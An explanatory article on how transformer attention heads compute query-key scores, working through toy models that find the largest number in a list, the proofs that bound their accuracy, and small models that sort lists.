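# How attention scores compare token values and positions

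## How attention scores are computed and what it means for them to compare

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and moves information between them through attention heads. A head scores every token it can read from and takes most of its output from the tokens with the highest scores. Because scores are numbers, they always rank the tokens. In a trained model, that ranking may follow an easily understood property, such as the size of a number or a token's distance from the end of the text.

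A model might read the list 3, 7, 5 and have to answer at the token after it. If the task is to find the largest number, the answer is 7. If it is to find the smallest number above 4, the answer is 5, and if it is to find the last item, the answer is also 5. A head could solve any of these tasks by giving the right token the highest score. The score would have to depend on the listed number alone for the first task, on that number and the 4 for the second, and on position for the third.

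### From tokens to scores

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and language models still follow much of its design. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same for every occurrence of that token, such as every 7 in the text. It then adds a vector for the token's position, because attention by itself ignores the order of the sequence. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

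An attention head multiplies the residual-stream vector at one position by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position it can read from by a second matrix to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Write xᵢ for the vector at the query's position, xⱼ for the vector at the key's, and W_Q and W_K for the two matrices. Then

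score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K.

M is the query-key matrix. Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's dimension, because they suspected that very large scores would make the gradients extremely small during training. This division scales all of a head's scores by the same factor, so we can fold it into W_Q and not write it separately.

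M need not be symmetric, so a query of 3 meeting a key of 7 may get a different score from a query of 7 meeting a key of 3. M also has low rank. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) notes that its rank cannot exceed the number of entries in each query and key. In the original model that number is 64, while the residual stream has 512 entries, so a head uses only a small part of what each position holds. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into low-rank components that people can interpret. Scores are high when a feature of the query and a feature of the key align in one of these components.

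Softmax then turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. In a model that predicts the next token, a query must not draw on later tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

The steps so far determine only where the head reads. The output-value circuit, which is the product of a value matrix and an output matrix, determines what the head writes once it has attended to a token. The head adds the weighted sum of these outputs to the residual stream at the query's position. After the layer's attention heads, the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately.

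### The four terms of a score

In the first layer, each residual-stream vector is a token embedding e plus a position vector p. Putting e + p into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMeⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ.

The token-token term pairs the query's token with the key's token, and only this term can compare a 4 with a 5. The token-position term pairs the query's token with the key's position. A head could use it to attend near the start of the text whenever the current token is a question mark. The position-token term pairs the query's position with the key's token, so a head can use it to favour certain tokens when the query is at certain positions. The position-position term depends only on the two positions, and a head that always attends to the previous token can rely on it alone.

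Trained models do not seem to use the four terms equally. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted all four for the language model BERT and found that the two mixed terms looked nearly uniform. They then built a version that dropped the mixed terms and gave words and positions separate matrices. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.96 for their baseline. That version also changed how the model treats the position of a special summary token, so the gain cannot be attributed to dropping the mixed terms alone.

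More direct evidence comes from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) removed one term at a time from the model's first-layer attention scores and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the two heads they show, the mixed terms again mattered less than the token-token and position-position terms. GPT-2's scores have six terms rather than four because the model adds a constant vector, or bias, to every query. The bias combines with the key's token and with the key's position to give two extra terms, both of which mattered even though they do not depend on the query's token or position.

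Normalisation complicates the split because most current models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before a head reads it. The amount of rescaling depends on the vector's original length, which depends on both token and position, so even the token-token term shifts a little with position. Menary and colleagues prove that the parts separate cleanly only if each has a constant length and they are all at right angles to one another. When they changed the lengths by up to about 10% in models trained on addition, attention jumped to a different token in about 1% of cases. Treating the parts as separate looks safe at most positions in GPT-2, because Kamoda and colleagues found that the variance of the position vectors is nearly constant except at the two ends of the context window, and that position and token vectors hardly overlap.

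The expansion also assumes that position enters as an added vector. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) compares this design with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that the token-token product itself changes with distance, and with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance.

The query-key table lists the token-token term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. It leaves out position. For the ten digits, the table has a hundred entries. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion, which is why Elhage and colleagues, who use such tables to study small models, compare it to a large database that one can query but not hold in mind. The table can be computed from the weights without running the model on any text. It describes first-layer heads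 best, because in later layers the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers.

### What softmax keeps and what it discards

Suppose a head assigns scores of 0, 2 and 1 to the items in the list 3, 7, 5. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Adding 100 to all three scores multiplies every exponential, and therefore the sum, by exp(100). This factor cancels in the division and leaves the weights unchanged, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

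This shift invariance makes a bias on the keys redundant, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. Such a bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query. A bias on the query still affects the attention weights, because it adds a different amount for each key. The invariance also means that scores in a query-key table are comparable only within a row, since softmax is applied to each row separately. A score of 9 in the row for 4 may mean less attention than a score of 2 in the row for 6.

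Within a row, the gap between two scores fixes the ratio of their weights. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the sum and leaves

weight(j) / weight(k) = exp(score(j) − score(k)).

A gap of g between two scores therefore multiplies relative attention by e to the g, which is about 2.7 for a gap of 1, 20 for a gap of 3 and 148 for a gap of 5. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) apply this rule in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to small transformers they trained to output the largest of four numbers. In these models, the score rises by 1.236 on average when the key's number increases by one, so each number gets about 3.44 times the attention of the number just below it. At that slope, the 7 in the sequence 3, 7, 5 would get about 92% of the attention.

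The gap between two tokens' scores sets the ratio of their weights, but each token's share of the total attention also depends on how many other tokens there are. If one token scores higher than n equally scored tokens by a gap of g, its weight is 1 / (1 + n·exp(−g)). With a gap of 5, it gets over 99% of the attention when there is one other token but only 13% when there are a thousand. It needs a gap of nearly 10 to get 95% with a thousand others. Scores that pick out the right item in a short list can therefore fail to do so in a long document, even if that item still has the highest score.

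### Three kinds of comparison

"Compare" can mean different things here, and the query-key table helps distinguish them. The scores below are invented. On the left, a head scores each key by its size. On the right, it gives each key above the query the negative of the distance between them, and gives every other key −10.

| Query token | Ranking: scores of keys 3, 5, 7 | Top key | Comparing with the query: scores of keys 3, 5, 7 | Top key |
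|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 7 | −1, −3, −5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 7 | −10, −1, −3 | 5 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 7 | −10, −10, −1 | 7 |

A head can find the largest number by ranking the keys in the same order for every query. All rows of the table then share that order, though some may have wider gaps between scores and so sharper attention. Trained models also rank keys this way by quite different properties. In GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues found that the term pairing the query's constant vector with the key's token falls as the token becomes more common, with a rank correlation of −0.68 in one first-layer head, so this term favours rare words whatever the query. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, found a similar pattern in image models, where a few patches of a picture draw most of the attention from all the others, especially in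 late layers. They gave each patch an explicit extra score b, which multiplies its weight by exp(b) before normalisation, and the learned b came close to the average score the patch received across queries. Both results show that it is not unusual for a head to rank keys independently of the query, though neither concerns the size of numbers.

To find the next number above 4, a head has to compare each key with the query. The top key must change with the query, so a single ranking of the keys isn't enough, and the queries and keys need more than one useful dimension. The simplest comparison is a test for equality. One first-layer head in GPT-2 does this, and its table has a bright diagonal because a token scores highest against itself. Another head pairs tokens that belong together. For the query "iens", the top two keys in the whole vocabulary are "sap" and "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens".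 Matching of this sort is common, but it doesn't involve order, so finding that a head tests whether two numbers are equal doesn't show that it can tell which is greater.

Position matters when several tokens match equally well. If the task is to report the largest number in the list 7, 3, 7, the tie is harmless because both matching tokens have the same value. But in the text "Ann has 3, Bob has 7, Ann has 5", a search for Ann's number finds two matches with different answers, and equal scores would blend the 3 and the 5. A small extra score that depends on position can break the tie. By the gap-to-ratio rule, an advantage of 0.1 for the later match moves the split only to about 52 against 48, while an advantage of 3 moves it to 95 against 5. When the task is to find the last item of a list, every token matches equally, so the result depends only on position.

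A single score can mix these ingredients because its terms add up. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits scores inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. In one example, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Part of the score came from a comparison with the query, in which "Mary" at the query matched a feature for "the token after Mary" at the key. Another part was a ranking that came from the query's constant vector, which favours names in general. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several such names, since the head should then choose the most recent, but they left that question to future work.

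### Moving a number without comparing it

Attention scores may also only determine which numbers are copied to a position, leaving the MLP there to compare them. Suppose one head copies the 7 to the final position and another copies the 4, each because of where the number stands in the text. The MLP at that position then receives both in the same residual stream. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, each hidden unit of the MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. If a unit has a weight of +1 on the direction that encodes the first number, a, and −1 on the direction that encodes the second, b, it outputs max(0, a − b), which is positive only when a is greater than b.

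The cases can produce the same attention weights on a single input. Heavy attention to the 7 in 3, 7, 5 could mean that the head ranks numbers by size, or that it attends to the second item of every list. Reordering the list to 7, 3, 5 distinguishes the two, because the weight either moves with the 7 or stays on the second item. Changing the 4 at the query to a 6 shows whether the scores also depend on the query's number. If the weights stay in the same positions after both changes and the model still gives the right answer each time, the comparison must happen outside that head's scores.

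## A small model that finds the largest number

Finding the largest number in a list is the simplest of these tasks, because one fixed ranking of the keys is enough. Gross and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) call it Max-of-K, where K is the length of the list. The slope of 1.236 per number used above comes from the transformers they trained for this task. These models are small enough that one can examine every attention score they can produce and prove a lower bound on their accuracy.

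Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP or normalisation. Its vocabulary is the whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the residual stream, queries and keys all have 32 entries. The input is four numbers, with repeats allowed. The model answers at the fourth number, which supplies the query, and the head can attend to all four. Its answer is the number with the highest output score.

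There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Training used 384,000 random ones, less than 2.5% of the total, and took under an hour on an ordinary processor. Gross and colleagues repeated the training with 151 random seeds and tested each model on every possible input. The average accuracy was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. On average, each model got about 13,400 inputs wrong. A few poor runs must account for many of these errors, because the standard deviation is larger than the average error rate of 0.0008.

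Without an MLP, the model cannot copy two numbers to the final position and compare them there, so it has to use attention scores to pick the largest. The study can therefore show how a head ranks numbers, but not whether a model with MLPs would rely on attention to rank them.

### Separating the numbers from their positions

Gross and colleagues regroup the four terms of the score into two. The query always comes from the last position, so its position vector never changes, and they treat it as part of the query's token. On the key side, they add the average of the four position vectors to every token embedding. Only each position's deviation from that average then counts as position. With M as the query-key matrix, this gives

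score = (e_q + p_last)ᵀ M (e_k + p_avg) + (e_q + p_last)ᵀ M (p_j − p_avg),

where e_q and e_k are the embeddings of the query's and the key's numbers and p_j is the vector for the key's position. The first term is the token part. It fills a table of 64 rows and 64 columns, which is the query-key table with a typical position built in. The second term is the position part, and it needs only four columns.

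The position part is small. Its entries have an average size of 0.31, and a difference of that size changes relative attention by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3.44 when the key's number goes up by one. When Gross and colleagues set the whole position part to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a change much smaller than the differences between runs. The models can do the task without using the order of the list, and if the largest number moves, the attention moves with it.

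### One ranking for every query

A table that ranks the keys in the same order for every query can be very simple. It can consist of a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Singular-value decomposition tests how close a table comes to this. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, from the largest to the smallest, and each piece has the form

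σ · u(query) · v(key).

The singular value σ gives the size of the piece, and u and v are each a list of 64 numbers whose squares add up to one.

In the token part, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the first piece is about 600 times larger than the second. Gross and colleagues found this pattern across all 151 models. A piece of size 13, spread evenly over the table, would change a typical score by only about 0.04.

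The query side of the first piece, u, is nearly constant. If all 64 entries were equal, each would be 1/8, or 0.125, and the measured value is 0.1243. The key side, v, rises steadily with the number, in nearly a straight line. Together they give every query the same ranking, with 63 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The average step from one number to the next is 1.236 after the usual division by the square root of the key's dimension, here √32, and about 7 before it.

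The nearly constant entries must still vary by roughly a tenth around their average of 0.1243, because their squares add up to one. The slope of the ranking should then vary by about a tenth from one final number to another. This agrees with a plot of the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, where light and dark bands appear because some queries focus on large numbers more sharply than others. The order of the keys stays the same, but the gaps between their scores widen or narrow.

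### Copying the number that wins

A head that attends to 40 still has to make the model output 40. The output-value circuit does this, and it can also be written as a table. Each row is an attended number, each column is a possible answer, and each entry is how much full attention to the row's number adds to the output score of the column's answer. If the head copies the number it attends to, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, where the attended number and the answer are the same.

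Gross and colleagues found that this holds for all but the smallest numbers. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for every number above a threshold that averages about 6.6 across the models, and it exceeds the other entries by about 21.7 on average. The failures on smaller numbers hardly affect the task, because a list has a maximum of 6 or less only if all four numbers are that small. This is true of 2,401 lists, or about one in 7,000. Even if a model got all of them wrong, they would make up less than a fifth of the average number of errors. Training does little to correct these failures because such lists rarely appear in it.

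Two smaller effects also contribute to the output. Attending to a particular position adds a negligible amount that doesn't depend on the number there. The final number's embedding also reaches the output directly, bypassing the head. This direct path has entries of about 2.5, much smaller than the differences in the copying table. In the closely studied model, it mainly gives a slight advantage to larger answers, which are more often correct, and an even weaker one to the number at the final position.

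### One 40 and three 39s

Most lists are easy for such a head because the largest of four random numbers is usually well above the second largest, by about 13 on average. A lead of even 3 multiplies the largest number's attention relative to the second largest by about 40. The hardest list to rank has one copy of the maximum and three copies of the number just below it, such as 40, 39, 39, 39.

With the average slope, the 40 gets exp(1.236), or 3.44, times the attention of each 39. But there are three of them, so its share is

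3.44 / (3.44 + 3) ≈ 0.53.

Each 39 gets about 0.155, and together they get 0.47. Almost half of the head's output therefore comes from the wrong number, even though the head ranks the numbers correctly.

The answer can still be right because the model only needs 40 to have the highest output score. The head's output is a weighted average of two rows of the copying table, 53% from the row for 40 and 47% from the row for 39. Suppose each row favours its own number over the other by the same amount, say 20. Attention to the 40 then adds 10.7 to its lead over 39, and attention to the three 39s takes away 9.3, leaving 40 ahead by about 1.4. The head's contribution would favour 39 only if the row for 39 favoured its own number by over about 15% more than the row for 40 did.

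A lead of 1.4 is also small enough for the minor influences to matter. The direct path helps 40 somewhat because it is larger, but it also helps 39 when a 39 is in the final position, as in three of the four possible orders. If position lowered the score of the 40 by 0.31 relative to the others, its share of attention would fall to about 46%. Determining whether a particular model gets this list right therefore requires looking at its copying table and direct path as well as the ranking.

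Only 252 of the 16.8 million lists have one copy of a number and three of the number below it, so a model could fail on all of them and still have an overall accuracy above 0.9999.

Longer lists make near-ties more common. The two largest of 20 random numbers between 0 and 63 are only about 3 apart on average. If one number is 1 larger than each of the 19 others, a slope of 1.236 gives it 15% of the attention, and a slope of nearly 3 would be needed to give it half. Gross and colleagues trained separate models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and these models could have learned steeper slopes. Their accuracy, estimated from samples, was 0.9990, 0.9988 and 0.995, respectively.

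### Proving how accurate the models are

The account so far is that the head attends to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Averages and plots support it, but they could hide exceptions, and the accuracy figure alone does not depend on the account at all. Gross and colleagues wanted to know how much of the accuracy the account could guarantee. Their proofs combine a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The calculation can use the account to skip cases, but wherever the account leaves something open, it has to assume the worst. A wrong or incomplete account therefore gives a low guarantee, never a false one. (Strictly, the argument treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, a gap that Gross and colleagues leave to future work.)

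The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. It gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average, and needs no understanding of the model. The number of arithmetic operations it takes grows with every number added to the list. For lists of 20 it would take about 2¹⁴⁸, far more than any computer could perform.

The cubic proof, so named because its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks far fewer lists. For the list 39, 25, 40, 12, Gross and colleagues prove that, with the order held fixed, the model's margin between a wrong answer and the right one lies between its margins on two simpler lists, 39, 39, 40, 12 and 25, 25, 40, 12. If the model gets both of those right, it must get the original right too. The proof therefore only needs lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the final number and one other. It covers different orders by assuming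 the worst case for position. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953 with about four million times less computation than brute force. For longer lists, it guarantees at least 0.941 for five numbers, 0.914 for ten and 0.884 for twenty, and each proof takes less than two minutes.

A proof that takes less than cubic time cannot check every combination of three numbers, but it can use the ranking. In the closely studied model, attention to the maximum usually favours the right answer by at least 7. The entries in the row for a smaller number typically span about 43, so if that number got as much attention as the maximum, it could add about 43 to a wrong answer in the worst case. For a number one step below the maximum, the lower attention reduces this to about 13, which is still more than the margin of 7. Three steps below, it is about 1.1, and four steps below, about 0.3.

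The sub-cubic proofs therefore use a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treat all numbers at least that far below the maximum alike, assuming that each interferes as much as the worst of them could. Lists containing a smaller number closer to the maximum than this gap are counted as wrong. These make up about 6.9% of all lists in the closely studied model. The basic version of the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702.

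| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every list | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Checks lists with at most three different numbers | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Does the same, but bounds each part of the model separately | 0.349 | 2²¹ |
| Keeps only the main ranking and bounds the rest carefully | 0.675 | 2²² |
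| Keeps only the main ranking and bounds the rest by its largest singular value | 0.284 | 2²² |

The drop from 0.702 to 0.349 comes from taking the worst case for each part of the model separately in the proof. The worst case for one part may require a number to have one value while the worst case for another part requires the same number to have a different value, which is impossible in a real list. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting off the average of a part that varies little, adding it to the other parts, and taking the worst case of the small deviation on its own.

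The proofs in the last two rows use the idea of a single ranking most directly. They calculate the large first piece of the token part exactly and put an upper limit on everything else, so the computation for the attention scores grows more slowly with vocabulary size. The computation for the output-value circuit still grows as fast as before, and for these small models the proofs need slightly more computation overall. For the same model, the guarantee depends heavily on how the proofs limit the remainder.

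### Why a small remainder can ruin a proof

The token part is the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and the key-side embeddings. Gross and colleagues removed the main structure from each matrix and multiplied what was left. In the model they studied closely, no two entries in the same row of this remainder differed by more than 1.85. One step in the ranking corresponds to a difference of about 7, so the remainder can shift the ranking by at most about a quarter of a step. Both figures are from before the division by √32.

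Shorter proofs are meant to avoid multiplying out the matrices, but without the product they have to assume that the errors in the four matrices line up in the most harmful way. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four gives a limit of 43, or about six steps. A measure that takes less computation, based on the sum of the squares of each matrix's entries, gives 2,732, or about 390 steps, while the whole ranking from 0 to 63 has only 63 steps. A more careful method lowers the limit to 5.67, less than one step, but still requires multiplying some of the matrices together. The version that avoids this gives 97, about 14 steps, and proofs that use it on the attention scores guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.32.

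The direct path is an even more extreme example. When Gross and colleagues used only singular values to bound its unexplained part, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0000034, or some 57 lists out of 16.8 million. That is about the number of lists that repeat a single number, such as 40, 40, 40, 40, and whose number the output-value circuit copies correctly. The proof guarantees little beyond lists like these, in which the head has nothing to choose between.

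### How complete the account is

"Attend to larger numbers" is a nearly complete description of where the head attends. One ranking accounts for almost all of the token part, and the models lose no accuracy without the position part. The low guarantees do not contradict this. Models with a guarantee of 0.70 still answer 99.9% of lists correctly, so the guarantee does not mean that the account fails on the other 30%.

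The proofs reveal some gaps in understanding, including one about copying. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with the output-value circuit, because they do not know how it copies 64 numbers through a residual stream with only 32 entries. They can multiply out the table and see the large diagonal, but they have no shorter explanation of why it is there. The model's output on near-ties, such as 40 against three 39s, depends on the values in this table.

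The remainder in the attention scores also has some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of similar size, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real model, a gap of about four standard deviations. The real errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is because a large maximum tends to be further above the runner-up, so training allows more error there. The remainder may also help explain why the guarantee differs between models. With one type of proof, the guarantee tends to be higher in models where the first singular value is larger relative to the second, although this ratio explains only about 40% of the variation.

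Researchers disagree about how much of the shortfall reflects missing understanding. Gross and colleagues think it is hard to prove things about networks largely because networks are hard to understand, and they propose using the quality of a proof to measure the quality of an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, attributes more of the shortfall to the demand for proof. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent.

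The experiment with random values supports ARC on this point. Shuffling the entries of a matrix leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so the crude limit would still be 2,732 for shuffled matrices, which contain nothing to understand. Better understanding might explain why the real remainder is 1.85 rather than 1.31, but it would not by itself close the gap between 1.85 and 2,732.

ARC's alternative is to estimate error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this approach to the same model, roughly following the cubic proof. ARC reports that the resulting estimates come much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs do. Unlike a guarantee, however, an estimate can be wrong if it misses some structure. Wu also measures a slightly different quantity, the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, and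 only on lists without repeats, which excludes the list with three 39s.

### Work since 2024

Later research on such proofs covers other tasks and larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that for networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, a more detailed explanation led to tighter guarantees without longer proofs. The paper also describes how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations at many layers into a shared set of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the error terms were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method gave useful bounds within single MLP layers.

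The guarantees for Max-of-K cover every possible list, but they depend on a model simple enough for someone to work out a proof by hand. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify narrower statements about attention, such as which tokens stay among the most attended under all small changes to one input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a method that changes the models themselves, building small circuits that an automatic solver can compare with a symbolic program. If the circuit and the program disagree, the solver can return an input on which they differ.

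## Small models that find the next larger number

Unlike Max-of-K, sorting a list requires a head to compare each key with the query, because the right key changes with each number the model writes. Suppose the input is 12, 15, 10 and a separator, and the model must write 10, 12, 15 one token at a time. The last token supplies the query. The head should attend to 10 when the last token is the separator, to 12 when it is 10, and to 15 when it is 12. After the first number, the target is always the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written.

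If no number repeats, the model doesn't need to track which numbers it has already written. Those numbers are all at or below the current one, so every remaining number is larger.

### The shape of the table

In the row of the query-key table for 10, the keys from 0 to 10 need low scores and 11 needs the highest. The scores must decline after 11, because 12 has to score highest when 11 is missing from the list, and 15 when 11 to 14 are missing. The row for 11 has the same shape, shifted one column to the right, so the whole table has low scores on and below the diagonal, a peak just above it and a decline further out. Scoring keys by their closeness to the query would not produce this shape, since 9 is as close to 10 as 11 is. Only the separator's row is a plain ranking, in which the smallest number scores highest.

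Small transformers learn roughly this table. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (Bagiński and Kolly, 2023) reports that one-layer sorting models without MLPs attend to numbers greater than the current one, with more weight on closer ones. The pattern was clearest in models with one head. *Mech Interp Challenge* (McDougall, 2023) presents a two-head sorting model as a public puzzle, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) uses the same design to study how the table develops during training.

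Their standard model has one layer, two heads and no MLP. Each list holds ten different numbers from 0 to 50, and the vocabulary has 52 tokens, one for each possible number and one for the separator. The residual stream has 96 entries, and each head's queries and keys have 48. They trained the model on 150,000 lists, using layer normalisation and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The trained tables have a band of high scores above the diagonal, and the output-value circuits copy the attended number. One head is enough for the task. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* (2024), an earlier post by the same researchers, reports that a one-head model reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps.

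### Sorting 12, 15, 10

At the separator, the smallest number gets the highest score, so the model writes 10. Urdshals and Urdshals work through the next step, assuming for simplicity that the output-value circuit copies 12 and 15 equally strongly. In the row for 10, the score of 10 itself is well below those of 12 and 15, so the head gives it little attention. The choice between 12 and 15 then depends on how much the score drops from one column to the other. The columns are three steps apart, so the difference is three times the slope of the row. With a slope of 1, for example, 12 would get exp(3), or about 20, times the attention of 15, so the model writes 12. In the row for 12, both 10 and 12 have low scores, which leaves 15 as the only candidate.

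If the list had held 13 instead of 15, the same slope would have given 12 only 2.7 times as much attention as 13. Trained heads often rank such close numbers wrongly. McDougall's solution to the puzzle describes three close numbers x < y < z, where the query x often attends more to z than to y. The model still outputs y, because attending to a number also slightly raises the output scores of numbers just below it and lowers those of numbers just above.

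As an invented example, suppose z gets 55% of the attention and y, its smaller neighbour, gets 45%. Suppose full attention to a number adds 10 to its own output score, adds 4 to its smaller neighbour's and subtracts 4 from its larger neighbour's. Then y scores 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7 and z scores 5.5 − 1.8 = 3.7. In such cases the attention scores only narrow the choice to a few larger numbers, and the output-value circuit picks the smallest of them.

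### How two heads share the work

In the standard model, the loss falls steeply for about the first hundred steps as the model learns to sort. For a while after that, both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divide the numbers between them, so that each head copies only certain blocks. In McDougall's model, one head handled roughly 28 to 37 and the other handled most of the rest.

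Urdshals and Urdshals call this arrangement vocabulary-splitting. As it forms, the local learning coefficient falls. This coefficient estimates a model's complexity from how broad the region of low loss is around its weights. The loss on ordinary lists also falls, so the divided arrangement is both simpler and more accurate than the overlapping one.

They explain the division by the slope of the rows. If a head covers a short block of numbers, its scores can fall more steeply within the block, relative to the overall size of its weights. Steep slopes matter most when neighbours in the sorted list are close together. They varied the average gap between neighbours roughly tenfold, and the gap multiplied by the slope, adjusted for the size of the weights, stayed near 0.5. Models trained on closer numbers also had smaller blocks.

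The division did not last in a model trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2 instead of the usual 4.7. One head's blocks shrank until they vanished, and the other head took over the whole range. The shrinking head then switched to copy suppression. It attends to much the same numbers as the copying head but lowers their output scores. Researchers had earlier found such heads in GPT-2, where they seem to reduce overconfidence. In the sorting model, the suppressing head increases confidence. Replacing its output with its average left the accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly and made the predictions less certain. The experiment measures only the net effect, and it remains unclear how lowering the score of an attended number favours the right answer.

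The spread of the gaps also matters. In one series of experiments with average gaps between 4 and 5.2, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other head's weights almost disappeared when the gaps ranged from 2 to an upper limit of 11 or less. Upper limits from 12 to 19 produced copy suppression, and limits of 21 or more produced a divided range. But the average and variance together don't determine the outcome. Lists of 22 numbers with an average gap of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 led to a divided range, while specially selected lists of ten with nearly the same figures, 2.4 and 2.7, led to copy suppression.

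### Weight decay and other settings

Without weight decay, the heads still divide the range, but the division is clear only for numbers below about 20, and the tables are noisier. The 2024 post measures how far a table's entries depend only on the difference between query and key, as they would if the model treated going from 10 to 12 like going from 30 to 32. This measure reached about 1.75 in the standard model and 0.8 without weight decay. But the model without weight decay had the lowest loss of any that Urdshals and Urdshals trained, so a model can sort very well with a noisy table.

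Layer normalisation affects performance more. Without it, weight decay pushed the tables into a simple low-rank pattern early in training, when the model was only 20% accurate. Accuracy later reached about 90%. Removing both layer normalisation and weight decay restored 100% accuracy, with an even less regular table.

With three heads, two split the range of numbers between them and one suppresses copies. With four, the extra head copies the whole range, so adding heads does not keep dividing the numbers into smaller shares.

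### Repeated numbers

A single attention layer cannot sort lists with repeated numbers without information about position, as Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. When a model sorts the list 3, 3, 7, the query token is 3 after both the first and second 3, but the next number should be 3 the first time and 7 the second. With position information, the model could compare the number of places left to fill with the number of list items larger than the current one. After two 3s, one place is left and one item is larger, so the model should move on to 7.

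Qi and Zhong (2023) describe this rule, but their models did not learn it cleanly. They trained one-layer, one-head models with no MLP or normalisation and about 15,000 parameters. A causal model that sorted ten different numbers from 0 to 14 learned the expected table, and key positions hardly affected it. The model passed a test on each of the 3,003 possible sets.

When Qi and Zhong allowed repeats in lists of numbers from 0 to 9, a causal model correctly sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of a harder set. For example, given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s. A bidirectional model, in which each position can read the whole list and outputs the number that belongs there after sorting, was much more accurate. Qi and Zhong found only two lists that it sorted incorrectly among a million more generated by the harder procedure, even though it also had to handle lists of different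 lengths.

The bidirectional model hardly compares numbers in its attention scores. For most positions it attends almost equally to all the numbers from 0 to 8, and the output-value circuit does the rest. Each number a in the list adds roughly min(0, a − x) to the output score of a candidate x. Attention to a start token, which grows with the position, adds a multiple of x. Counting positions from k = 0, the total is

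score(x) = (k + 0.5)·x + Σ min(0, a − x), summed over the numbers a in the list.

Each time x rises by one, the first part adds k + 0.5 and the second part subtracts one for each list number x has passed. The total rises until x has passed k + 1 numbers, so it peaks at the number that belongs in position k. This also works when the list contains repeated numbers. For the list 3, 3, 7 and k = 1, the total rises by 1.5 per step up to 3 and then falls by 0.5 per step, so the answer is 3. For k = 2, it rises by 2.5 per step up to 3 and by 0.5 per step up to 7, and then falls, so the answer is 7.

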